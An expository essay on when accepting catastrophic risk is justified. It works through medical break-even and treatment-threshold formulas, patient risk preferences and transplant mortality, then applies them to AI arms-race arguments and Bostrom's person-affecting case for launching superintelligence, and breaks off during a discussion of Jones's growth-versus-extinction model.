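# When accepting a catastrophic risk is justified: dangerous treatments and races against a rival

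## Two arguments for taking a dangerous step

Some decisions risk catastrophe, a loss that nothing can later make up for, such as a patient's death or, at worst, the death of everyone. People who take such risks, or urge others to, mostly defend them in one of two ways. They argue that holding back would probably end in disaster too, or that somebody worse will take the dangerous step if they don't. Doctors and generals have long relied on these arguments. Much of the recent writing about them concerns artificial intelligence, because some of the people building it think it could bring enormous benefits but could also wipe out humanity.

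A woman has a cancer that will probably kill her within a year. Her oncologist offers a drug that kills one patient in five almost at once and gives the other four about ten more years. Few people would call her reckless for taking it, although she would never accept a one-in-five chance of death to drive a car or go on holiday.

Now suppose a government's physicists report that a new kind of bomb is possible. The ministers dread it and would prefer that nobody ever had one. But an enemy state has physicists too. The ministers think it would be worse if only the enemy had the bomb than if they had it themselves, so they start building one.

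### The arguments as premises

The treatment argument is the patient's reasoning that a large risk is worth taking because doing nothing is likely to end in disaster. It requires at least four premises.

1. Without the step, disaster is likely anyway.
2. If the step goes well, it removes that danger or most of it.
3. The step may itself cause a catastrophe, but the chance is small enough, given the first two premises, that the step beats doing nothing.
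4. No other available course does better, and that includes taking the same step later.

People who use the argument tend to dwell on the first two premises. The fourth is easy to forget, but the argument fails without it. If a second drug works as well and kills one patient in fifty, the woman should refuse the first one, however grim her prognosis. Her case also depends on a fifth premise, usually unstated because it is obvious there, that the life at stake is hers and she has agreed to the risk. If a step endangers other people, its defenders have to explain what entitles them to impose that risk.

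The ministers are using the rival argument, which is that a dangerous project is worth pursuing because a competitor will otherwise complete it with a worse result. The rivals may be states, companies or laboratories. For two states, the premises are roughly as follows.

1. If our state holds back, the rival will complete the project anyway.
2. The outcome will be worse if the rival completes it first.
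3. By pursuing the project, our state has a fair chance of preventing that worse outcome.
4. Our pursuit of it does not create more danger than it removes, for instance by making the rival hurry.
5. Nothing else, such as an agreement or better defences, would do as well.

In everyday debate the argument is much shorter. Katja Grace, in TIME in 2023, reported a version common among AI researchers, that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. This version includes the first two premises and leaves the listener to supply the other three. Grace went on to question the comparison with an arms race.

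Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, similarly divides the case for an American race against China into four claims: some possible AI technology would let one superpower dominate the world; it would be good for the United States to get there first; the United States can build the technology soon enough to justify the cost; and trying to build it is the country's best option even after accounting for its rivals' reactions. Mateusz complains that people usually argue about the last claim and treat the others as background. Advocates of racing can also sidestep the problem of reactions by asserting that China would race whatever the United States did. If that were true, an American project could not provoke a Chinese one, which would establish much of premise 4 above. It would not establish all of it, since two states that were always going to race can still make each other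 careless.

This argument is current in Washington. In 2024 a US congressional commission on relations with China called for a programme to build artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs. Artificial general intelligence means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the recommendation as part of a story that the superpowers are already racing. They doubt that story and warn that acting on it could start such a race.

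People often make the two arguments together. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, asks why anyone would build something they thought had a 25%, or even a 5%, chance of wiping out their species, and can think of two reasons. Somebody else will build it if they don't, and it might make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. Smith suspects the first matters more to the companies building it.

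Both arguments deny that holding back is safe, but the danger comes from the disease in one and from the rival in the other. Unlike a disease, a rival may well speed up on learning that it has competition. The arguments can also conflict: if a safer drug is on its way, the treatment argument may favour waiting for it, while the rival argument favours haste. And if the project really is a cure that everyone would share, a rival who completes it successfully also delivers the cure, which weakens the rival argument by making it less terrible to lose the race. Anyone who relies on both arguments has to say which benefits depend on who finishes first.

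### Expected value and the break-even risk

Premise 3 of the treatment argument compares taking a gamble with not taking it. The standard way to make this comparison is by expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Philosophers more often speak of expected utility, where "utility" is a number for how good or how preferred an outcome is.

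Suppose the woman with cancer cares only about years of life. The drug gives her an 80% chance of ten years and a 20% chance of none, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 years. Refusing it gives her one year, so taking the drug is much better in expectation. It would remain the better choice until the risk that it kills her reached 90%, because a 10% chance of ten years is worth one year. That 90% is her break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which taking the step and refraining are equally good in expectation.

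The baseline is what would happen without the risky step, which for her is one more year of life. A man whose cancer grows slowly might live another nine years untreated. The same drug would give him eight years in expectation, because it kills one patient in five and gives the others ten years, so he would lose a year on average by taking it. His break-even risk is 10%.

Both sums depend on how much each outcome is worth, not just on how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who faces a 60% chance of rain and must decide whether to take an umbrella. If a wet walk scores 0, a dry walk with the umbrella 5 and a dry walk without it 10, taking the umbrella has an expected score of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella now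 has an expected score of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. So two people can agree that human extinction is the worst outcome and still disagree about whether to run a given risk of it, because they disagree about how much worse it is than the other outcomes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 entry on rivals to expected utility calls it the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends, but lists four standing challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. All four can arise when the possible loss is a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe also weakens a familiar defence of the theory, that maximising expected value is profitable over a long run of bets, because a gambler who may lose everything on the first bet cannot count on a long run.

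### Compared with what?

Public arguments about dangerous projects often start with a percentage, and sometimes end there. Smith reports that Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, once put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 2%, and that Dario Amodei, the head of its competitor Anthropic, has repeatedly given a 25% chance of things going very badly. Whether these risks are too high depends on the alternative. Accepting a 2% chance of extinction would be terrible if the alternative were a long and peaceful future, but justified if the step removed a 30% chance of extinction from some other source.

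In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a 1980 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues argued that deciding whether a risk is acceptable always means choosing between alternatives, so no single all-purpose number can express how much risk a society should accept. They found that how the problem is defined, including which options and consequences are considered, often determines the result. They traced some of the most bitter political disputes to disagreements over that definition.

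Government economists routinely make this comparison. Under Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations, US agencies are supposed to measure a proposed rule against their best estimate of the world without it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) reports that the 2003 version came back into force after the Trump administration withdrew a later revision, and that agencies often fail to meet the circular's analytic requirements.

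The baseline is a forecast of what would happen without the step, and both sides of a dispute have an incentive to skew it. Opponents of the step describe life going on much as before, while supporters describe deaths and dangers slowly accumulating. Even if an honest forecast is very bad, it shows only that doing nothing is a poor option, not that this step is the best alternative.

People compare AI development to such different things because they choose different baselines. Critics have likened it to Russian roulette. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, answers that it is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

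Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers kills the player about 17% of the time. A healthy person with forty years to live who plays for the thrill reduces their expected remaining life to about thirty-three years and gains nothing lasting. A heart patient facing the same one-in-six chance of dying in surgery might have six months to live without the operation and twelve years if it succeeds. Surgery raises the patient's expected remaining life from six months to ten years. The same risk has opposite effects on expected life entirely because the patient, unlike the player, is already in danger without taking it. This is easy to miss because surgery concentrates the danger in one afternoon, while heart disease spreads it over months in which no single day looks especially risky.

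Whether a dangerous step is more like surgery or Russian roulette depends on the baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody took the step. If a captor will certainly shoot a prisoner who refuses to play roulette, pulling the trigger once raises the prisoner's chance of survival from zero to five in six, so playing is like having surgery. A bypass for a man with a healthy heart is like roulette, because he doesn't need it. Comparing a project to either one therefore makes a claim about the baseline, and that claim needs its own evidence. The prisoner's position also resembles the rival argument, because the danger in refusing comes from what another person will do, so a sensible prisoner would want to know whether the captor would really shoot.

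### What the arguments turn on

A case can do well on most of the following questions and still fail on one.

- How bad is the baseline? An oncologist can consult the records of earlier patients. A forecast for a whole civilisation has no such records behind it.
- Is there a safer alternative, perhaps a smaller version of the step or a different remedy for the same danger?
- Does waiting help? A more skilful surgeon may become available, but the disease advances in the meantime.
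- How well does anyone know the odds? The one-in-five figure for the cancer drug could come from a trial. Altman's 2% and Amodei's 25% are personal judgements, they do not describe quite the same event, and they differ by a factor of more than ten.
- Who bears the risk, and who agreed to it? Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves consent out altogether, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built an AI far more capable than humans.
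- Does one's own act change what the rival does? Mateusz cites the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as the events that led the Soviet Union to build its own nuclear arsenal. If a rival is racing mainly because it sees others race, then the first premise of the rival argument is partly the work of the people who rely on it.

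## When a dangerous treatment is worth it

The treatment argument is appealing because it draws on medicine, where patients accept serious risks of death every day and doctors can often roughly estimate those risks. The calculation that gave the woman with cancer a break-even risk of 90% can be written as a formula that applies to any treatment.

### The break-even formula

Let x be the chance that the treatment kills the patient at once. Let T be the life expectancy, in years, of patients who survive it, and N the life expectancy of the same patients if they go without. Someone who takes the treatment has a chance of 1 − x of living T years on average, and otherwise gets nothing. So the treatment lengthens life in expectation if

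(1 − x) × T > N

and the break-even risk is

x* = 1 − N/T.

The largest acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of N to T. A treatment that doubles the life expectancy of its survivors is worth a risk of up to 50%, whether that means going from one year to two or from twenty to forty.

Real treatments often fail without killing anyone. Suppose a disease kills untreated patients after one year on average. Of the patients who survive an operation for it, 40% live another 20 years and the other 60% live one year, as they would have without it. Survivors then have a life expectancy of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 1 = 8.6 years, so the break-even risk of dying in the operation is 1 − 1/8.6, or about 88%. At that risk, average survival would be the same with or without the operation, even though fewer than one patient in twenty would be cured.

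A person who has only a 5% chance of having the disease, and who will live 20 years if they don't have it, can expect 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.05 years without the operation. If they have the operation and survive, they can expect 0.05 × 8.6 + 0.95 × 20 = 19.43 years. Their break-even risk is about 2%. For a person who is certainly healthy, it is zero, since the operation can only shorten their life.

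| Chance of having the disease | Expected years without the operation | Expected years after surviving it | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 8.6 | 88% |
| 50% | 10.5 | 14.3 | 27% |
| 20% | 16.2 | 17.7 | 9% |
| 5% | 19.05 | 19.43 | 2% |
| 0% | 20 | 20 | 0% |

The tolerable risk drops quickly as the diagnosis becomes less certain. It falls by more than two thirds when the chance that the patient has the disease goes from 100% to 50%, even though the disease is just as deadly and the operation works just as well. Anyone who compares the response to a public danger to surgery therefore has to show how likely the danger is, as well as how bad it would be.

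Patients also care about the quality of their lives, not just the length. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer for physicians, describes a man with chronic pancreatitis, a painful inflammation of the pancreas. His surgeons were reluctant to operate because the operation killed about 5% of patients. He could expect to live 20 years with or without surgery, so counting years alone, his break-even risk was zero. But he told his doctors that he would give up eight of those years to be free of pain, which makes 20 years in pain worth 12 healthy ones. The operation relieved the pain in about 60% of patients, so survivors could expect 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 12 = 16.8 healthy years, and the break-even risk was about 29%. (The primer gives 16.8 as the value of choosing surgery, which omits the 5% who die. Including them lowers it to about 16, still well above 12.) The surgeons agreed and scheduled the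 operation.

### Treating before the diagnosis is certain

Doctors usually face the calculation the other way round. They know roughly how dangerous the treatment is, and want to know how sure they must be of the disease before they use it. Two American physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, published a formula for this in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set it out as follows. The benefit B is how much better off a sick patient is with the treatment than without it. The harm H is how much worse off a healthy person is for having had it. If p is the probability of disease, treating gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain and loss are equal when

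p = H / (H + B).

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which the doctor should treat. It is 50% when benefit and harm are the same size, and 10% when the benefit is nine times the harm.

If the operation in the table kills 20% of the people who have it, a sick patient's life expectancy rises from 1 year to 0.8 × 8.6 = 6.88 years, so B is 5.88 years. A healthy person's falls from 20 years to 16, so H is 4 years. The threshold is 4 / (4 + 5.88), or about 40%. If the operation killed only 2%, the threshold would be about 5%, which matches the table's 5% row read in the opposite direction.

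If a treatment is safe and useful, the probability of disease needed to justify it can be very low. Some patients with a suspected clot in the lung are allergic to the dye that the definitive test requires. According to *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, many physicians would start these patients on blood thinners if the chance of a clot were as low as 5% to 10%.

Tuberculosis is a harder case for the theory. Doctors often have to decide whether to treat it before they have a reliable test result, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed attempts to work out how sure they should be. Calculations based on the benefits and harms of treatment favor treating tuberculosis of the lungs once its probability reaches about 2% to 3%. Most doctors, when asked directly, say they would want a probability of at least 20% to 50%. In a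 survey of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the intuitive threshold was 52.5%, but the same people's estimates of each benefit and harm implied a threshold of 2.8%.

The doctors' estimates of the individual harms were close to those in the medical literature, so factual errors probably don't explain the gap. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors consider causing a death by needless treatment worse than allowing one by withholding treatment. Including costs and the regret doctors expected to feel in the Rwandan calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%.

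A threshold of 2.5% means that treatment helps a sick patient 39 times as much as it harms a healthy one. To raise the threshold to 20%, a doctor would have to give the harm about ten times as much weight, and to raise it to 50%, 39 times as much. Some extra weight on harm that doctors themselves cause seems defensible, and many moral traditions would require it, but a factor of 39 is much harder to defend to the family of a patient who died without treatment.

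Doctors' choices fit the theory more closely when they consider particular patients. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues describe, clinicians read made-up cases of people with HIV who might have tuberculosis, and said whether they would treat, test or do neither. They required less certainty before treating when the patient's prospects without treatment were worse. Their choices implied a treatment threshold of about 80% for hospital patients in a stable condition, 3.4% for unstable ones, and close to zero for unstable patients who might have tuberculosis of the brain lining.

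According to Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, the original formula assumes that only one illness is in question, that a well-defined and effective treatment exists for it, and that the benefits and costs are finite. Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. *Threshold analysis* (2017) adds the chance that the treatment fails, as the operation above does for 60% of the patients who survive it.

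Djulbegovic and colleagues address a different limitation, which is that the patient is often not ill yet and the "disease" is an event the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second blood clot. For these patients, they find that treatment is worth it when the risk of the event exceeds the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. If a blood thinner prevents 80% of clots and causes an equally serious bleed in 4% of the people who take it, it is worth taking when the risk of another clot exceeds 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. A patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot should take it only if that risk exceeds 10%. This threshold is closer to most arguments about public dangers, where the disaster that might occur without action also hasn't happened yet.

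### What a test is worth

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a third option to treating and not treating, which is to test first. This option replaces the single treatment threshold with two. If the probability of disease is below the lower one, the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. If it is above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the doctor should test and base treatment on the result.

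Both depend on how good the test is. Its sensitivity is the share of sick people it correctly flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy people it correctly clears. With the same B and H as before, and a test that is itself harmless,

testing threshold = (1 − specificity) × H / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]

test-treatment threshold = specificity × H / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B].

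At the lower threshold, the benefit of treating sick people who test positive equals the harm of treating healthy people who test positive. At the upper threshold, the benefit of not treating healthy people who test negative equals the harm of not treating sick people who test negative.

If a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is available before the operation that kills 20% of patients, the testing threshold is about 7% and the test-treatment threshold is about 86%, so the test is worth doing over most of the range of disease probabilities. It is most useful near 40%, the treatment threshold without a test, where treating and not treating are almost equally good. In a group of 100 people, 40 of whom have the disease, people live 12.4 years on average if surgeons operate on nobody. If surgeons operate on everybody, the operation kills 20 people and the average is again about 12.4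 years. If they test first, they operate on 36 of the sick and only 6 of the healthy, and the average rises to 14.3 years.

The test cures nobody, but it is worth nearly two years per person because it directs the dangerous treatment to people who could benefit from it. In this example, even a test that killed one person in ten would be better than treating everyone or treating no one. People who argue over whether to take or refuse a dangerous step can miss the option of testing first, which is likely to matter more when they are more uncertain.

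*The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, however, recommends testing only if the result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. A man with typical angina, chest pain closely linked to exertion, has about a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal result on an exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start medical treatment at well below 76%, so they would treat him whatever the test showed. There is no reason to delay a decision for an inquiry that could not change it.

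Time can also be decisive, because watching how an illness develops is a kind of test that gives the disease longer to do damage. In the South African study, clinicians' choices implied using a rapid genetic test on a stable hospital patient if the probability of disease was between about 8% and 97%. For an unstable patient, the upper threshold was only 23%, above which their choices favoured treating at once.

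### What patients accept

These formulas show which decision follows from how someone values the possible outcomes, but not what a patient ought to want. Patients value those outcomes differently from their doctors, from healthy people and from one another.

In *Attitudes to chemotherapy*, Slevin, Stubbs and colleagues (1990) used questionnaires to find out what benefit would make chemotherapy worthwhile to different groups. They surveyed newly recruited cancer patients, a matched group of people without cancer, cancer specialists, general practitioners and cancer nurses. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* reports that 53% of the patients in that study would accept an aggressive treatment for a 1% chance of cure, compared with 20% of the cancer specialists, 19% of the matched group, 13.5% of the nurses and 12.5% of the general practitioners.

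If a cure means living 20 years instead of one, a 1% chance of cure adds only about ten weeks of life on average. So most of these patients either placed a special value on the possibility of cure or thought the misery of treatment mattered less than healthy people imagine. The melanoma study found the same ordering with a weaker incentive. In that study, 24% of patients, 10% of healthy people and 7% of physicians would take a treatment with side effects for a 1% chance of longer survival.

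The pattern has exceptions. *Assessing patients' needs and preferences in the management of advanced colorectal cancer* describes a 1995 study by Bremnes and colleagues in which patients demanded a higher chance of cure than any other group did, although those under 40 would settle for 7%. Patients also differ widely from one another. In *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, Silvestri, Pritchard and Welch (1998) asked people with lung cancer to imagine having four months to live and to name the smallest gain in survival that would justify chemotherapy. Some would have accepted it for one extra week, while others would have refused it even for two extra years.

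These patients mostly agreed to bear side effects. People can be much more cautious when a treatment might kill them immediately. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer, who could choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered a better chance of surviving five years, but some patients would die of the operation itself. The researchers found the patients "quite averse" to risking immediate death. When they combined those attitudes with survival data, they found that radiation was the better choice for several of the patients.

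To measure this sort of aversion, the researchers asked about gambles. Suppose a man is indifferent between five more years of life for certain and an even chance of living 20 years or dying now. Then five years are worth half as much to him as 20. If his other answers fit the same pattern, the value he places on remaining life grows with the square root of its length, and the break-even formula has to use those values instead of years. For the drug in the earlier example, which gives survivors ten years instead of one, his break-even risk is 1 − √1/√10, or about 68%, instead of 90%. If he could expect nine years without the drug, his break-even risk would be about 5% instead of 10%.

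The interviews may have exaggerated how cautious patients are. Bursztajn and Hamm (1982), in *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment*, pointed out that the questions used a 50% chance of dying immediately, and wondered whether patients would have answered more boldly if offered a 50% chance of dying within a week. Someone with a religious objection to suicide might refuse to consider such a gamble, and so seem more afraid of risk than they are. Fear soon after a diagnosis can make the answers more or less cautious. McNeil's group later switched to gambles in which the bad outcome was death in a few months.

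The danger in that choice now looks small. Pharmacy Times' *Surgery vs Radiation* reports on about 85,000 patients with early-stage lung cancer. Of those who had surgery, 2.1% died within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of those who had focused radiation. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the treatment.

More recent surveys ask people to choose between pairs of imaginary treatments, and researchers infer from their choices the largest risk they would accept. One survey, reported in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, concerned CAR-T, a therapy that uses engineered immune cells, for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Patients who were willing to trade risks against benefits accepted up to an 8% chance of death from treatment in return for five years before relapse instead of three. If relapse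 meant immediate death, the simple formula would allow 40%. But many patients live on after a relapse, so the two extra years are worth less than two extra years of life, which explains some of the gap. Other patients mainly wanted to keep the risk of death as low as possible, whatever the benefit.

People will not always take a large risk, even for a complete cure. *Risk willingness in multiple system atrophy and Parkinson's disease understanding patient preferences* reports what chance of sudden death patients said they would accept to be rid of their symptoms. The median answer was 1% for multiple system atrophy and 0.055% for Parkinson's disease. The formula would predict a higher figure for multiple system atrophy, which generally progresses faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The middle half of the answers for multiple system atrophy ranged from 0.001% to 25%,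 so a single figure is a poor summary of what patients would accept.

How well existing treatment works also seems to affect how much risk people will accept. In *Different diseases, different needs*, a survey about gene therapy for inherited metabolic diseases, 80% of people with Gaucher disease type 1 always chose their standard treatment in the questions about mild side effects. Of the 17 men with Fabry disease, 71% always chose the gene therapy. Standard treatment works well for most people with this type of Gaucher disease, so they have more to lose by switching.

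### Patients who misjudge the odds

A patient's willingness to take a risk is good evidence that the risk is worth taking only if the patient understands the choice, and many apparently don't. *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (Weeks, Catalano and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy for lung or colorectal cancer that had already spread when doctors found it. At that stage chemotherapy can add weeks or months of life and may relieve symptoms, but it does not cure the cancer. Interviewers asked how likely the patients had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not give the correct answer, "not at all likely".

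Those percentages include people who said a cure was "a little likely", didn't know or declined to answer, so they overstate the number who confidently expected one. The researchers also had no recordings of what doctors had told the patients, and some patients may have known the truth but preferred not to say it to a stranger. Still, later studies had similar results. *Clinicians' and Advanced Cancer Patients' Estimates of Treatment Efficacy and Toxicity*, a Spanish study, found that 74% of patients misjudged whether treatment could cure them. *Expectations concerning cancer treatment* found that 78% of patients with inoperable lung cancer rated their expectation of a cure as high or very high, compared with 21% of the oncologists.

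Better-educated American patients were no less likely to be mistaken, at least on the main measure. Those who gave their doctors the highest ratings for communication were more likely to be mistaken than those who gave low ratings. This may be because patients like doctors who leave them some hope, and Weeks and colleagues warn that honest doctors may lose some of their patients' goodwill.

This mistake can change the decision. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients would accept a toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure but refuse it for a substantial gain in life expectancy with no chance of cure. If such patients wrongly believe they have a small chance of cure, they may agree to chemotherapy they would otherwise turn down. Slevin's finding that half of patients would gamble on a 1% chance is therefore a poor defence of treatments that cannot cure them.

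### A treatment that often kills

Donor stem-cell transplants are among the most dangerous treatments in regular use. Doctors use chemotherapy, sometimes with radiation, to suppress or destroy the patient's blood-forming cells, and then infuse a donor's. The donor's immune cells can attack any remaining leukaemia, but they can also attack the patient's healthy organs. Infections may kill the patient before the new immune system has recovered. Specialists track the danger by non-relapse mortality, the share of patients who die without their cancer returning.

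The figure varies widely between patients. *Clinical outcomes and relapse patterns in pediatric acute leukemia patients* reports 6.8% after 100 days and 13% after two years for Brazilian children with acute leukaemia. *Anti-T-lymphocyte globulin (ATLG) compared to post-transplant cyclophosphamide as GvHD prophylaxis* reports about 20% after three years for patients with acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, with 13% among those aged 36 or under and 28% among older patients.

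Patients in a more desperate position run larger risks. *Early allogeneic stem cell transplantation after melphalan-induced aplasia leads to long-term survival* followed 50 people whose acute myeloid leukaemia had not responded to initial treatment. Within 100 days 26% had died without a relapse, and within two years 38% had. If such a patient could expect to live six months without the transplant, and those who survived it lived five years on average, the break-even risk of dying from it would be 90%.

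The formula also counts every death from treatment as immediate, which overstates the harm of transplants. *Sequential conditioning in hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* reports that among older people with high-risk blood cancers, non-relapse mortality was between 0% and 6% at 100 days, depending on the type of donor, and between 18% and 29% at five years. Some of those who eventually died of the transplant may have lived longer than they would have without it.

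These odds also change over time. *Haematopoietic stem cell transplantation outcomes for teenage and young adult patients* reports that, in British registry data, the rate of non-relapse death fell by about 6% with each later year of transplant, which would almost halve it over a decade. Doctors may be slow to notice such improvements. *How risky is a second allogeneic stem cell transplantation?* explains that doctors were still discouraged from offering a second transplant by figures from before 2009, which showed about 40% of patients dying from the procedure. The researchers suspected that it had become considerably safer and went back to the European records to check.

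### The conditions behind medical risk-taking

A high break-even risk is not enough to make a dangerous treatment acceptable in practice. Doctors also rely on several conditions.

1. The patient has a serious disease, and tests have confirmed it. Doctors relax this when delay could be fatal, as with suspected tuberculosis of the brain lining, but the drugs they give for that are far less dangerous than a transplant.

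2. No safer treatment would do as well. If one exists, N in the formula should be life expectancy with the best alternative, not life expectancy with no treatment at all. The operation that gives survivors 8.6 years has a break-even risk of 88% against doing nothing. Against a harmless drug that gives six years, it has a break-even risk of 30%.

3. Somebody has measured the odds in similar patients. This is less straightforward than it sounds, because doctors can count deaths after an operation but can't usually withhold a standard treatment just to see how long people live without it. Doubilet and McNeil (1982) had to estimate the comparison indirectly for stomach cancer. They concluded that surgery lengthened life for the average patient up to the age of 80 and made no difference at 90. So even in medicine the baseline may be partly a calculation.

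4. The person who runs the risk is the one who stands to gain. There are exceptions, such as people who give stem cells to a relative, but doctors hold the risk to a healthy donor far below what they would accept for the patient.

5. The patient has agreed to it, or someone entitled to decide for them has. Consent matters morally in its own right, and it also lets patients apply their own values to a choice on which they differ enormously. Weeks and colleagues argue that patients who don't understand that chemotherapy can't cure them may not have given true informed consent.

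6. Doctors can stop. They give chemotherapy in cycles and can abandon it if it does more harm than good. They prescribe blood thinners for three to six months after a clot and then, as Djulbegovic and colleagues describe, weigh the remaining risk of another clot against the risk of bleeding. A transplant is different, because once intensive chemotherapy has destroyed the patient's marrow there is no safe way to call it off. The hospital can still stop offering transplants if too many patients die, since each failure kills one person and leaves the doctors alive to learn from it.

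## Whether ordinary death justifies a large risk, and how long to wait

A treatment that often kills makes sense only for someone already in serious danger. Bostrom argues that everyone is in such danger. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people now alive will die within several decades. He compares building advanced AI to surgery because it might be worth a large risk to all of us if it could prevent most of those deaths.

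### The argument, premise by premise

1. Everyone now alive will die, most of them within several decades, unless medicine improves enormously.
2. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could bring about that improvement. It could cure diseases and restore old people to youthful health.
3. It might instead kill everyone soon after its makers launch it.
4. Nothing safer would bring comparable cures soon enough for most people now alive.
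5. The way to weigh these possibilities is by how long, and how well, people who already exist can expect to live.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence could save people who will otherwise die, and accepts that it could also kill everyone. He mostly assumes that nothing safer would work in time, since the main models have people living 40 more years on average without superintelligence. He adopts the standard in premise 5 for this analysis, without claiming that it is right all things considered.

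That standard is a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts future people whose existence depends on our choice. Extinction is much worse on the impersonal view, because it prevents every later generation as well as killing the present one.

Decker states the person-affecting case more bluntly in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calling extinction "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen". Decker also argues that nobody can consult the people who would be born in a world without advanced AI, because even a slight change in the timing of conception would produce different people. A reader replied that if only the living count, bringing their deaths forward matters a great deal. Eight billion people with 40 years left would lose 320 billion years of life. Bostrom's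 version of the argument does count this loss.

### The go/no-go rule

Suppose first that there are only two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching raises the quality-adjusted life expectancy of people now alive if

x < 1 − q0m1 / (q1m0).

Here m0 is a person's chance of dying in a given year without superintelligence, and m1 is that chance after a successful launch. The weights q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is before and after the launch.

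If the yearly chance of death never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that chance. So q0/m0 is a person's quality-adjusted life expectancy without the launch, and q1/m1 is their quality-adjusted life expectancy after a successful one. The rule is therefore the medical break-even formula, 1 − N/T, in different symbols.

Bostrom gets the 40 years of remaining life by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from world life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. For life after a successful launch, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. About 0.07% of them die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If quality of life stays the same, the limit on acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit is 98.6%. If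 superintelligence adds only 20 years, raising remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

Bostrom told one reader that the 1,400 figure was somewhat arbitrary, and that he used it to show that life expectancy could rise even if the risk was quite high. The limit depends on this figure and other assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
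| None | 97% |
| The value of a life grows with the square root of its length | 83% |
| There is a one-in-five chance of getting the same longevity without superintelligence | 78% |
| Failure is as bad as 1,400 good years are good | 49% |
| Each year of life counts 3% less than the year before | 44% |
| Life expectancy rises only to 60 | 33% |
| Only one person in a hundred gets the longer life | 25% |
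| Life expectancy rises only to 60, and each year counts 3% less than the year before | 15% |

Readers of Bostrom's paper raised two of these possibilities. One asked why everyone should expect to get the new medicine, when rich people or powerful countries might keep it for themselves. If only 3,000 billionaires got it, the world's average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Another pointed out that a badly made superintelligence might do worse than kill people, such as help a few people enslave the rest.

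Several of these limits are still very high. Sam Altman once put the chance of extinction at 2%, which is below all of them, so anyone who accepts that figure and the person-affecting view should prefer launching now to never launching. Launching now may still be wrong, because waiting may be better than either.

### Longer lives or richer ones

The 97% comes entirely from longer life. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction would be worth taking mainly for economic growth. (The *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024.)

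In the simplest model, a society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises consumption per person by, say, 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones shows that the society should stop when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which is 10 in this example. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them, so this value rises towards 10.

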